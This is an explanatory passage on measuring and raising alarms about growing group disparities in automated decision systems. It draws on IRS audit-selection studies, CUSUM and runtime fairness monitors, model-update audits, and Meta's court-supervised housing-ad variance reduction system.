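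The comparison also assumes that users of one model do not affect users of the other, but on a job site they do. If the live model leads more men to apply for a job and one of them gets it, nobody served by the frozen model can have that job. Employers also see applicants from both groups and may change what they advertise. Both gaps then change, and the difference between them no longer measures the loop.

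Assigning each region to a single model, as Ozeki and Noda did with Japanese prefectures, reduces this interference but makes the comparison less precise. Japan has only 47 prefectures, so there are at most 47 separate units to compare, even with millions of workers.

### Checking the reward against another outcome

The methods so far assume the reward is accurate, so any prejudice in it carries over into their results. Suppose customers approve only 55% of group B's repairs, although more than 55% are good. An operator who checked whether B's share of jobs matched its ratings could find a perfect match and report that the system was fair.

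A second outcome can expose the bias:

1. Choose an outcome that the raters do not influence, such as an inspection by someone who does not know who did the work.
2. Draw a random sample of cases from each group, including people with low ratings.
3. For each group, subtract the average independent outcome from the average reward.

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 randomly chosen repairs by each group. They approve 60% of group A's repairs, the same share as customers do, and 64% of group B's, where customers approve 55%. The inspectors' figure for B is accurate to within about 3 points, so the 9-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A strict inspector would lower both groups' results, so the comparison between groups matters more than either figure alone.

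One example of a faulty reward is the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, uses it partly to judge how well it selects tax returns for audit. The IRS counts an audit as a successful "change" if the taxpayer does not answer its letters or answers inadequately, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

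Suppose half the people in each of two groups owe more tax, but 20% of the first group and 40% of the second do not reply to an audit. If the IRS audited 100 people in each group, it would record 60 changes in the first (20 non-replies and half of the other 80) and 70 in the second (40 non-replies and half of the other 60). The second group would look less honest, although both groups are equally honest.

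The division that audits these returns also uses past results to plan new audits. GAO warns that it could therefore keep selecting the kinds of returns whose filers do not respond, rather than those with confirmed errors. This would be a feedback loop driven by a biased reward, though GAO did not measure whether any gap had grown. The IRS agreed to calculate the rate without the unanswered audits. In the example, this gives 50% for both groups, but only because the people who replied were as honest as those who did not.

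### What random tax audits revealed

The IRS also has an unusually good random slice. Alongside its ordinary audits, it randomly selects some returns within categories based on income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. Because the IRS knows each return's chance of selection, researchers can weight the results to represent all taxpayers.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, combined these audits with data on about 148 million returns for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They calculated the racial gap in audit rates using two methods, which gave 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. A check against voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race, indicated that one method underestimated the gap and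 the other overestimated it, so the true gap should lie between the two figures. In relative terms, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

A large part of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues looked for the cause in 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014, to avoid the selective feedback in ordinary audit records. They ranked the EITC claimants in this sample by different criteria and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, which matches the actual audit rate for EITC claimants.

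| Basis for choosing whom to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True total of underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total of underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True amount of wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted amount of wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the system is designed to find. People who hid large amounts of business income were disproportionately non-Black, while mistakes about which children qualified for a credit were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The IRS's main program for selecting EITC returns looked for wrongly claimed credits. A practical reason to prefer such cases was that auditing an EITC return without substantial business income cost about $23, compared with $370 for one with it.

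Prediction errors widened the gap. Choosing taxpayers by the true amount of wrongly claimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but choosing them by the predicted amount produced a gap of 1.75. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check who a child's parents are more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

This is strong evidence about the reward, but not about whether the gap grew. Elzayn and colleagues found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018, so there is no sign that the gap was widening quickly. They had no frozen selection system to compare with, so they could not measure how much the loop contributed.

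Even line-by-line audits are an imperfect standard. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) explains that the IRS raises its estimate of tax underreported by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion to allow for what examiners miss, but has not studied why they miss it. If examiners miss hidden business income more often than mistakes about children, selecting returns by the true amount of underreported tax would shift audits even further away from Black claimants than the table shows.

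### Combining audits with measurement

Random audits are expensive, and many of them fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers at Stanford and the IRS therefore looked for a bandit algorithm that could find underpaid tax and still estimate the total accurately. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, call their method Adaptive Bin Sampling. In each round it works as follows:

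1. Predict how much underpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. Sort the returns into bins with similar predictions.
3. Draw a bin at random, with a higher probability for bins with higher predictions.
4. Pick a return at random from that bin, and repeat until the audit budget runs out.

Every return keeps a known chance of selection, so the inverse-probability estimator applies. Henderson and colleagues tested the method on past random audits from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data. The table gives the results for the settings that found the most tax:

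| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error in the estimated total | Spread of the estimates | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, with a model fitted to all audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, with its random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
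| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

(The average error is what remains after averaging the 20 runs. The spread is the standard deviation between runs.)

Greedy selection found slightly more tax than the other methods, but only its lead over random selection exceeded the margin of error. The changing mix of returns each year gave it some variety without deliberate exploration. But its estimate of the total was off by 16%, because its audits did not represent the population. Choosing 10% of the audits at random cut this error by more than half.

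Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates are unbiased but vary widely, which the average error does not show. Taking bias and spread together, one of its estimates would typically be wrong by about 31%, compared with 10% for epsilon-greedy with a model. An agency that needs a single figure for this year might reasonably prefer the biased method. For detecting a loop, bias is the more serious problem, because random noise averages out over the years, while a bias that changes as the system narrows its choices can look like a real trend or hide one. Adaptive Bin Sampling can guarantee each bin a minimum probability, which reduces the noise but loses some revenue.

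UCB, which adds an exploration bonus for uncertainty, audited more high-income taxpayers than the greedy method did, without finding more tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that results for this group are harder to predict, partly because the amounts vary so much. Such a bonus can therefore keep sending audits to a group even when more data would not help.

The last column shows how random treatment burdens the people who receive it. More than half of the random audits found almost nothing. An audit can also delay a refund that low-income taxpayers depend on, since the IRS typically freezes it. Concentrating the random picks where predicted underpayment is high spares many honest people an audit. In hiring, an operator can randomise in a way that helps people, by offering extra interviews at random instead of refusing them at random. For some decisions, there is no acceptable way to randomise,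 and the operator has to rely on weaker evidence.

### A shrinking random sample

The IRS has since tried to reduce the racial gap. In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) said it had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live and was piloting two other ways of selecting EITC returns. In a letter to the Treasury Department (2024), an advisory subcommittee reported that the IRS had also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from one stream of returns and now adjusted its selection as the mix of filers changed. In January 2026, ten senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that it was unclear whether the IRS could keep its commitment after losing over a quarter of its staff.

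Checking whether the changes worked has become harder because the IRS has cut the random sample to save money. GAO's *Tax Gap* puts the sample at about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 and about 4,000 for most years since 2017. The number of EITC returns in the sample fell from over 2,500 a year to under 500. If, say, a fifth of these came from Black taxpayers, the margin of error on a rate of 50% in that group would rise from about 4 percentage points to about 10.

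For tax year 2019, the IRS selected 4,000 returns with its old sampling method and another 4,000 with a new one based on machine learning. Continuing both could have provided a lasting comparison, but the IRS dropped the old method after that year, before it had the full results. The new method selects only 1,500 returns a year through a draw in which every return has a chance, and the other 2,500 because they seem likely to produce large tax changes. GAO found that the documentation was too incomplete for an analyst to run the new models independently, which would have made it difficult to preserve a frozen copy. The IRS had filled most of these gaps by August 2025, but GAO reports that work on a process for validating the models was on hold.

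The random sample may soon matter more. At least one of the IRS's long-standing selection models is trained only on random audits, so its selections do not affect its training data. Several newer models are trained on tax returns, without using audit results. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, recommends using the results of ordinary audits to refine these newer models (*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, 2025). For example, the models could stop suggesting issues that consistently yield nothing. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

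This could make the models more accurate, but it would also introduce selective feedback, because few examiners will look for an issue that a model no longer flags. As a partial safeguard, TIGTA proposes studying the productive issues that examiners add on their own initiative. But examiners add issues only to returns that the IRS has already chosen to audit, so random audits would still be the only way to find errors on other returns.

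## Measures and alarms for a disparity that grows over time

To detect a feedback loop from logs, an operator must calculate the same measures for each group every week and have a rule for deciding when a change is too large to be chance. The operator should choose the measures and the rule before launch, because people are tempted to pick a lenient measure once a gap has appeared.

### What to measure for each group

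Four measures are worth tracking:

| Measure | Calculation | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure gap | A group's share of a stated baseline, minus its share of exposure | Immediately |
| Error gap | Difference between groups in the rate of wrong decisions | When outcomes arrive |
| Reward gap | Average reward minus average independent outcome, compared between groups | After an inspection or similar check |
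| Leaving gap | Difference between groups in the share of users who stop using the system | After a fixed waiting period |

The size of an exposure gap depends on the baseline. Suppose women receive 30% of the exposure on a site that recommends candidates to employers. They make up 40% of registered candidates and 33% of those who meet the employers' requirements, and a frozen model would give them 31% of the exposure. The gap is 10, 3 or 1 percentage points respectively, and only the last measures amplification. The operator therefore has to state the baseline, as Meta does when it compares the people who saw a housing advertisement with those eligible to see it.

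Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, warns that researchers often propose measures without establishing which recommendations would get the best or worst score. Some measures cannot be calculated in certain cases because they divide by zero. For example, the ratio of one group's exposure to another's is undefined when the second group has no exposure.

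A ratio between groups can also hide large changes in each group's rate. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusted the decision thresholds of a model that predicts loan defaults. Before the adjustment, the model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.78 times as often as the richest, and afterwards 0.97 times as often. The ratio fell because the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in each of the four groups, up from under 4%. Operators should therefore report each group's rate alongside the gap.

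Measuring error rates requires outcomes for people the system turned down, which usually come from a random slice. The reward gap helps distinguish two kinds of prejudice. If the gap stays constant while a group's share of picks falls, a fixed penalty is the more likely cause. If it widens as the share falls, the raters may be favouring people like those already chosen.

The leaving gap matters because departures can make the other measures look better. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) also uses the example of non-native speakers who give up on a voice assistant. Suppose an assistant misunderstands 10% of native speakers' requests. Among 1,000 non-native speakers, it misunderstands 40% of requests from 400 people with strong accents and 10% from the other 600, for an average of 22%. If half of the 400 leave, the average falls to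 17.5%. The error gap narrows from 12 points to 7.5, although the assistant has not improved.

### Why the trend matters more than the level

A large gap may be shrinking and a small one growing. Dividing each period's gap by the previous one shows which is happening:

| System | First four gaps, in points | Ratio of each gap to the last | Gap after 12 more periods from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
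| Shrinking | 6.0, 5.4, 4.9, 4.4 | 0.9 every time | 1.7 |
| Levelling off | 2.0, 3.0, 3.5, 3.75 | 1.5, 1.17, 1.07 | 4.0 |
| Compounding | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7 | 1.1 every time | 6.3 |

At the first measurement, the shrinking system's gap is three times as large as the compounding system's, but by the end it is only about a quarter as large. A ratio above 1 means the gap is growing, but a single ratio doesn't show how large the gap will get. The gap that levels off grows fastest at first, and only the fall of its ratio towards 1 distinguishes it from a runaway loop.

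Weekly ratios are too erratic to serve as an alarm, especially when the gap is small. If chance can move each measurement by a point, a steady gap of 2 points may appear as 1 point one week and 3 the next, a ratio of 3. Ratios work better on quarterly averages. For a weekly alarm, an operator needs a rule that adds up small increases and lets random ups and downs cancel out.

### The cumulative-sum rule

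The cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM) does this. It comes from industrial quality control, where engineers use it to notice a machine slowly going out of adjustment. Each week the operator calculates

new sum = old sum + this week's gap − normal gap − allowance,

and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The normal gap is the average during a period when the system was stable. The allowance is the extra amount the operator is willing to ignore. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a set level.

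Suppose the normal gap is 2 points, the allowance 0.5 and the alarm level 3, and the gap starts to grow by 0.3 points a week:

| Week | Gap | Gap minus 2.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

The alarm sounds in week 6, when the gap is 3.8 points. A fixed limit of 5 points would not trigger an alarm until week 10. The sum was last at zero in week 1, which suggests the problem started around then.

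### False alarms and delay

Real measurements vary by chance, so a CUSUM alarm will sometimes sound when nothing has changed. Suppose each weekly gap has a standard error of 1 point, which takes about 1,800 people per group if the system shows a vacancy to 10% of them. A standard approximation then gives these averages for a system whose true gap stays at 2 points:

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Week of the alarm in the example, without noise |
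|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 years | 6 |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 7 |
| 5 | 18 years | 7 |

Raising the CUSUM level from 3 to 5 delays the alarm by only one week here, because the growing gap adds more to the sum each week. The fixed 5-point limit would produce a false alarm about every 14 years, so a CUSUM level of 5 is the fairer comparison, and it still raises the alarm three weeks before the fixed limit does. Noise narrows this lead somewhat, because a chance high reading can push the measured gap past the fixed limit before week 10.

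These figures assume the operator knows the normal gap. If the gap is really 2.5 points but the operator enters 2, the error uses up the whole allowance, and an alarm level of 3 produces a false alarm about every 17 weeks. Averaging 16 stable weeks would estimate the normal gap to within about half a point, which is barely enough, so a longer baseline or a higher alarm level is safer.

The operator should also keep the sign of the gap, which shows which group is behind. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) explains that dropping the sign inflates small gaps, because chance differences in opposite directions no longer cancel out. With 500 people in one group, 2,000 in the other, and a true rate of 50% in both, the measured gap without its sign averages about 2 points.

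### A CUSUM monitor compared with windowed tools

Narla applied the rule to 21 combinations of model and data set, in fields such as criminal justice, lending and education. After adjusting each model to reduce its gap, Narla simulated a drift that took the gap 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor added up any excess of the gap over 0.11, which is a conventional limit of 0.1 (10 percentage points) plus an allowance of 0.01. It raised an alarm when the total passed 0.1.

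Nine models triggered the alarm within two periods of deployment because the adjustment had never brought them below the limit. Five were within the limit at first and triggered the alarm seven or eight periods into the drift. The other seven never triggered it, though one of them, a model of school performance, reached a gap of about 0.13 near the end of the simulation. If the gap had stayed there, that model would have triggered the alarm within five more periods.

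The limit of 0.1 makes this monitor better suited to checking compliance than to detecting a feedback loop. A gap could grow from 2 points to 9 without adding anything to the sum. To detect amplification, an operator should instead measure the excess over the system's own normal gap or, better, over the gap under a frozen model.

Commercial monitoring tools often judge each period separately. Narla describes Amazon SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates bias measures for each scheduled window of data and sends an alert if the window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. Narla did not test the two approaches against each other, but the earlier example allows a rough comparison. With a standard error of 1 point and an upper limit of 2.5 points, the whole 95% interval lies above the limit once the measured gap passes about 4.5 points, in week 9. This rule would give a false alarm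 about every 140 weeks. A CUSUM with an alarm level of 3 would give false alarms slightly more often, but it reacts in week 6. Both would react to a sudden jump from 2 points to 6 in the first week.

### Monitors with guaranteed error bounds

Runtime monitors estimate the gap and its margin of error and update both after every decision, whereas a CUSUM alarm provides neither. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that need no access to the model. They assume that the process is a Markov chain, which moves between states, such as "applicant from group A" and "loan granted", with probabilities that are unknown but never change.

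To compare approval rates, the monitor pairs each applicant from one group with one from the other and averages the differences. For any one moment, the margin of error is

√[(range² / 2t) × ln(2/δ)],

where t is the number of pairs, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and the range is 2 because each difference lies between −1 and 1. The smaller group limits the number of pairs, however many applicants the larger one has.

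This margin is valid for a single check at a time chosen in advance. An operator who checks after every decision has many more chances to be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. At any given toss, a 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, but over an endless series of tosses it is certain to miss at some point. They therefore also give a wider margin that holds at every moment simultaneously. With δ at 5%, their formulas give:

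| Pairs of applicants | Margin for one check | Margin for unlimited checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

The monitors took less than a millisecond per update in simulations of a bank and a college. They need far more data when they cannot observe everything that affects the outcome. In a lending simulation with hidden credit scores, estimating the difference in approval rates with a margin of error of 10 percentage points would have taken about a trillion observations, because the monitor had to allow for the possibility that the process stays in an unusual phase for a very long time.

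The assumption of fixed probabilities is a serious limitation for detecting loops, since retraining changes those probabilities. A monitor that averages over the whole history also reacts slowly. If the gap is 2 points for 50 weeks and then 5 points for 10 weeks, the average is only 2.5 points.

Henzinger and colleagues' 2023 monitor can track a gap that changes over time, but the operator must supply a "change function" that gives the effect of each event. In their lending example, a repayment raises the borrower's credit score by one point, which raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N. A lender may know this rule because the scoring system defines it, but a music service has no such rule for how much one recommendation changes a listener's taste.

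A monitor cannot predict the long run without some assumption. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove this with a system that always produces one result until an arbitrary date and the opposite result from then on. Before that date, its record matches that of a system that never switches, so no monitor can predict the long-run average from it. Even without an assumption, a monitor can report the results so far.

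### Auditing a model that keeps changing

Audits can take months, and the owner may replace the model before the auditor finishes. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) looked for a way to certify some replacements in advance. In their method, the owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the set of models it may switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap in positive decisions between two groups, then looks for models in the set that have the same gap. The owner can switch to one of these without changing the audited result.

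The number of decisions the auditor needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. It also grows with the variety of ways the possible models can treat the groups differently. This variety never exceeds the usual measure of how hard the model itself is to learn, because many different sets of decisions produce the same gap. For example, a straight line can divide three suitably placed people into accepted and rejected in eight ways, but Ajarra and Basu count only five that differ in how they treat the two groups. If the set of models has unlimited complexity, no finite sample is enough.

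Tests of the method on criminal-justice and student data replaced a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on the criminal-justice data and 0.8 on the student data. But the certificate covers only the population that supplied the sample, so if a feedback loop changes who applies, the same model can produce a different gap. Keeping the gap unchanged also preserves any initial unfairness.

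Ceross and Zhu ask more directly whether updating has made the gap larger than it would have been under the original model. They run the updated model and the frozen original on the same new records, which have known outcomes and which neither model has trained on, and subtract one gap from the other. As with a frozen model whose rankings nobody sees, this comparison leaves out any effect on users' behaviour.

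The subtraction can also understate the increase in the gap. Suppose the frozen model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points, with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. Because the method ignores the sign of each gap, chance adds about 2 points to the frozen model's measured gap and almost nothing to the updated model's. The average measured increase is therefore about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging ten periods cuts the random spread by two thirds but leaves this 2-point bias unchanged.

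In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, each with ten periods of 1,250 records, Ceross and Zhu compared two common ways to calculate a confidence interval from the same data. They counted an audit as conclusive if it could place the change above, below or within a margin of half a point.

| Method | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile interval | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
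| Basic interval | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The second method produced five times as many conclusions, but about 10% of them were wrong, compared with 4% for the first. In thirteen audits, the result was that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. An operator should therefore choose the method and the margin before seeing the results.

### Missing, sparse and late data

Many operators do not record race, and some do not record sex. They can estimate race from a surname and an address using Bayes' rule:

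probability of a race, given name and address ∝ (share of people with that surname who are of that race) × (share of that race who live in that area).

For example, suppose 30% of people with a surname are Black and 70% are white, and an area contains three times as large a share of the Black population as of the white population. The odds that a person with this surname and address is Black are (0.3 × 3) to (0.7 × 1), a probability of about 56%. This assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. First names can provide a similar estimate of sex.

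If an operator sorts people into two groups this way, mistakes mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. When the mistakes are unrelated to how the system treats people,

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap,

where a and b are the shares of people in each labelled group who really belong to it. With shares of 90% and 70%, the measured gap is 60% of the true one. In the CUSUM example, the normal gap would appear as 1.2 points and its growth as 0.18 points a week, and the alarm would sound in week 9 instead of week 6.

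Mistakes that do depend on treatment can distort the gap in either direction, which is why Elzayn and colleagues used two estimates to bracket the racial gap in tax audits. The measured gap can also shrink over time while the true one stays the same, if neighbourhoods become more mixed and addresses predict race less accurately. Asking a small random sample of users for their race each year, with the option to decline, would help detect this.

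Even with perfect labels, separate checks by race and by sex can miss a problem. Suppose four groups of equal size see a job advertisement at these rates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5% | 15% |
| White | 15% | 5% |

The average is 10% for each race and each sex, yet Black women and white men see the advertisement a third as often as the others. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ling and Ziani (2026) point out in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* that the number of combinations can double with each added characteristic, so ten yes-or-no characteristics give up to 1,024.

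Small groups can also dominate a summary. In Narla's criminal-justice data, one model had an error gap of 100 percentage points. The test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and leaving out groups with fewer than 30 records reduced the gap to 30 points. But an operator who always leaves such groups out will never discover how the system treats them. Combining several months of their data is better, although it delays the alarm.

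Pooling data from similar groups is faster. In simulations with book and board-game ratings, Ling and Ziani found that recommenders did better with pooled data when people in a combination of groups liked much the same things as the broader groups they belonged to, but did better learning separately when preferences differed. A monitor that pools data faces the same trade-off and could average out the disparity it should detect.

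Monitoring more groups also produces more false alarms. With an alarm level of 3, one measure produces a false alarm about every 118 weeks, but 20 independent measures together produce one about every six weeks. Raising the level to 5 extends the interval for the 20 measures to nearly a year. The operator can also choose a few primary measures in advance and use the rest only to investigate.

Late outcomes delay the alarm by the same amount of time. If it takes 12 weeks to learn whether a decision was wrong, an error gap that follows the CUSUM example triggers the alarm in week 18, when the current gap is 7.4 points. Exposure gaps can be measured immediately, so they can give an earlier warning. The operator should also compare outcomes over the same length of time, such as defaults within 12 weeks of each loan. Otherwise, recent borrowers will appear more reliable because they have had less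 time to default.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm shows that a gap has probably grown, but not why. Before launch, the operator should name one person with the authority to pause retraining, and a deputy. Neither should need permission from the team whose targets depend on clicks or sales. For a system that retrains weekly, the response could run as follows:

1. On the same day, the engineer on duty checks for faults in the data, such as missing logs, a new filter, or a change in how the system labels groups. The engineer also looks for outside events, such as a new advertising campaign.
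2. If the data are sound, the responsible person pauses retraining before the next scheduled run. The current model stays in use, so the pause is cheap and easy to reverse. It stops the model from learning from further skewed data but does not close the gap.
3. Within a week, analysts compare the live model with the frozen one. If the gap has grown equally under both, retraining is probably not the cause, and they should look at prices, the mix of users and other outside changes.
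4. If the gap has grown only under the live model, they use the random slice and the independent outcome to find the mechanism.
5. The responsible person decides whether to restore an earlier model, and records the reasons.

The right fix depends on what is causing the disparity. If the groups do equally well in the random slice but receive different exposure, the operator should correct for uneven data collection or explore more. If the reward doesn't match the independent outcome, the operator should change the reward. If users' behaviour has changed, the operator can train on data from the random slice or limit how strongly recent behaviour affects the model.

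A rollback makes sense when the live model's gap exceeds the earlier model's by more than the agreed margin and the earlier model also serves the disadvantaged group better in absolute terms. Ceross and Zhu stress looking at each group separately, since a gap can narrow just because the better-treated group is doing worse. For loans or jobs, where waiting for certainty can seriously harm people, the operator may require less evidence to roll back than to return to normal.

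During the investigation, an operator can also limit the gap by overriding some decisions. Cano and colleagues describe "enforcers" that override a decision only when the gap would otherwise be too unlikely to end the period within a permitted range. Their efficient versions require accurate knowledge of how the system behaves, which an operator may lack just after an alarm. Changing a hiring or lending decision because of a person's group may also be unlawful.

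Restoring an old model is not enough if the next retraining uses the same logs. In the CUSUM example, the sum began to rise in week 2, so analysts should exclude or reweight data from about that week onwards. They should test the retrained model on a small share of users before resuming scheduled retraining. The operator then resets the sum to zero but should keep the normal gap at 2 points. If the operator raised it to 3.8 points after the alarm, the disparity could grow by the same amount again, from a higher starting point, before anyone had to respond.

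## Outside checks: Meta's housing advertisements and the legal duty to monitor

Outsiders see the results of the checks described so far only if the operator volunteers them or the law compels their release. The fullest public record of a legally required check concerns Meta's housing advertisements. A 2022 settlement with the US government required Meta to measure how far the audience for each housing advertisement on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger differed from the people eligible to see it, to reduce the difference, and to report the results every four months.

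### What Meta agreed to

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in advertisements for it. The department alleged disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. It said Meta deliberately classified users by such traits and designed algorithms that relied on them. It also alleged disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent.

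Meta denied wrongdoing and settled at once. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a $115,054 penalty and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct the audiences of housing advertisements while they run.

"Variance" here is not the statistician's variance but a difference between two sets of shares:

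variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |group's share of the baseline − group's share of the advertisement's showings|

For example:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the baseline | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of the advertisement's showings | 12% | 18% | 60% | 10% |
| Difference, in points | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10%, which is the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another to match the baseline.

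The baseline comes from the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of advertisements they saw. If an audience contains 1,000 women who each saw 300 advertisements and 1,000 men who each saw 200, the baseline is 60% women.

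This choice accounts for heavier users of a platform seeing more of everything, but it also makes the baseline move with people's habits. If the women in the example used the platform less and saw only 200 advertisements each, the baseline would fall to 50% women, and a smaller share of housing advertisements going to them would count as fair. The measure therefore misses loops that drive a group away, like the one in which non-native speakers give up on the voice assistant.

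### How the system changes an audience

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advertisement's score in the auction for each showing:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the person will act + quality score

Advertisers normally set a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each person. VRS multiplies that bid by another number. Suppose an advertisement has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05. Its total is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a rival with 0.27. If VRS raises the bid by a fifth, to 12, the total becomes 0.29 and the advertisement wins.

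A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower each bid. It uses the latest variance and a list of numbers summarising the person's activity, with no label for the person's race or sex. Meta then measures the audience again, and the new result affects later bids. VRS is therefore also a feedback loop, but one designed to shrink a gap.

VRS changes the bid but not the estimated chance of action. If retraining made those estimates more skewed each month, VRS could compensate with larger changes to the bids. For example, the variance without correction might grow from 12% to 20% over a year while VRS held the reported figure at 4%. People would be better off than without the correction, but an outsider who saw only the reports would not know that the skew was growing. Meta would have to report the average change VRS made to bids for each group to reveal it.

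### Targets and results

The targets are for "coverage", the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance stays within a limit. A Justice Department letter to the court (2023) set them in three stages. The table shows the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 showings, which were the vast majority, and the results for two later periods.

| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
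|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met all four targets in both periods, and every result improved from the first period to the second. Meta also met the slightly lower targets that applied when advertisements shown 300 to 1,000 times were included.

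Few live systems have a public record of a gap between groups over time, so these figures are valuable. But they can't show whether a feedback loop was at work, because there is no comparison with the same advertisements without VRS. They also omit the direction of each difference. If Black users' share of showings is 10 points too low for two advertisements, the figures are the same as if it were 10 points too low for one and 10 points too high for the other.

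### What the reviewer could verify

The settlement required an independent reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, the Justice Department agreed, and Meta paid the fees. Anyone either side had already consulted on the case was ineligible.

For each housing advertisement with at least 300 showings, Meta supplied the number of showings for each group, the baseline and its own variance calculation. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in both periods. This rules out errors in the arithmetic and in Meta's reporting of the totals. But if Meta had miscounted the showings or assigned them to the wrong groups, both calculations would have the same mistake.

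Guidehouse could not examine individual users' records, so it tested Meta's methods on synthetic data covering ten days of advertising. In these tests, Meta's method of sampling users for the baseline behaved like random sampling.

According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in March, Meta looked into the test results and found that the software drawing the samples had often returned too few people. In data from late November and December 2023, only 89.8% of samples contained at least three quarters of the users requested; the expected figure given in Guidehouse's October report was 99.9%. Guidehouse estimated how much the fault could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would have met the targets anyway. The narrowest margin was 1.2 percentage points, for race among all advertisements with at least 300 showings.

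Guidehouse also had to accept several of Meta's choices. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and assigns a race when the estimated probability reaches 50%. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this threshold but considered 50% reasonable because it is commonly used. If errors in these estimates shrink a gap to 60% of its true size, as in the earlier two-group example, a true variance of 15% would appear as 9% and pass.

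Meta also adds random noise to the race totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. Guidehouse found that the noise could reduce the measured variance of advertisements with few showings, but not by enough to affect its conclusions.

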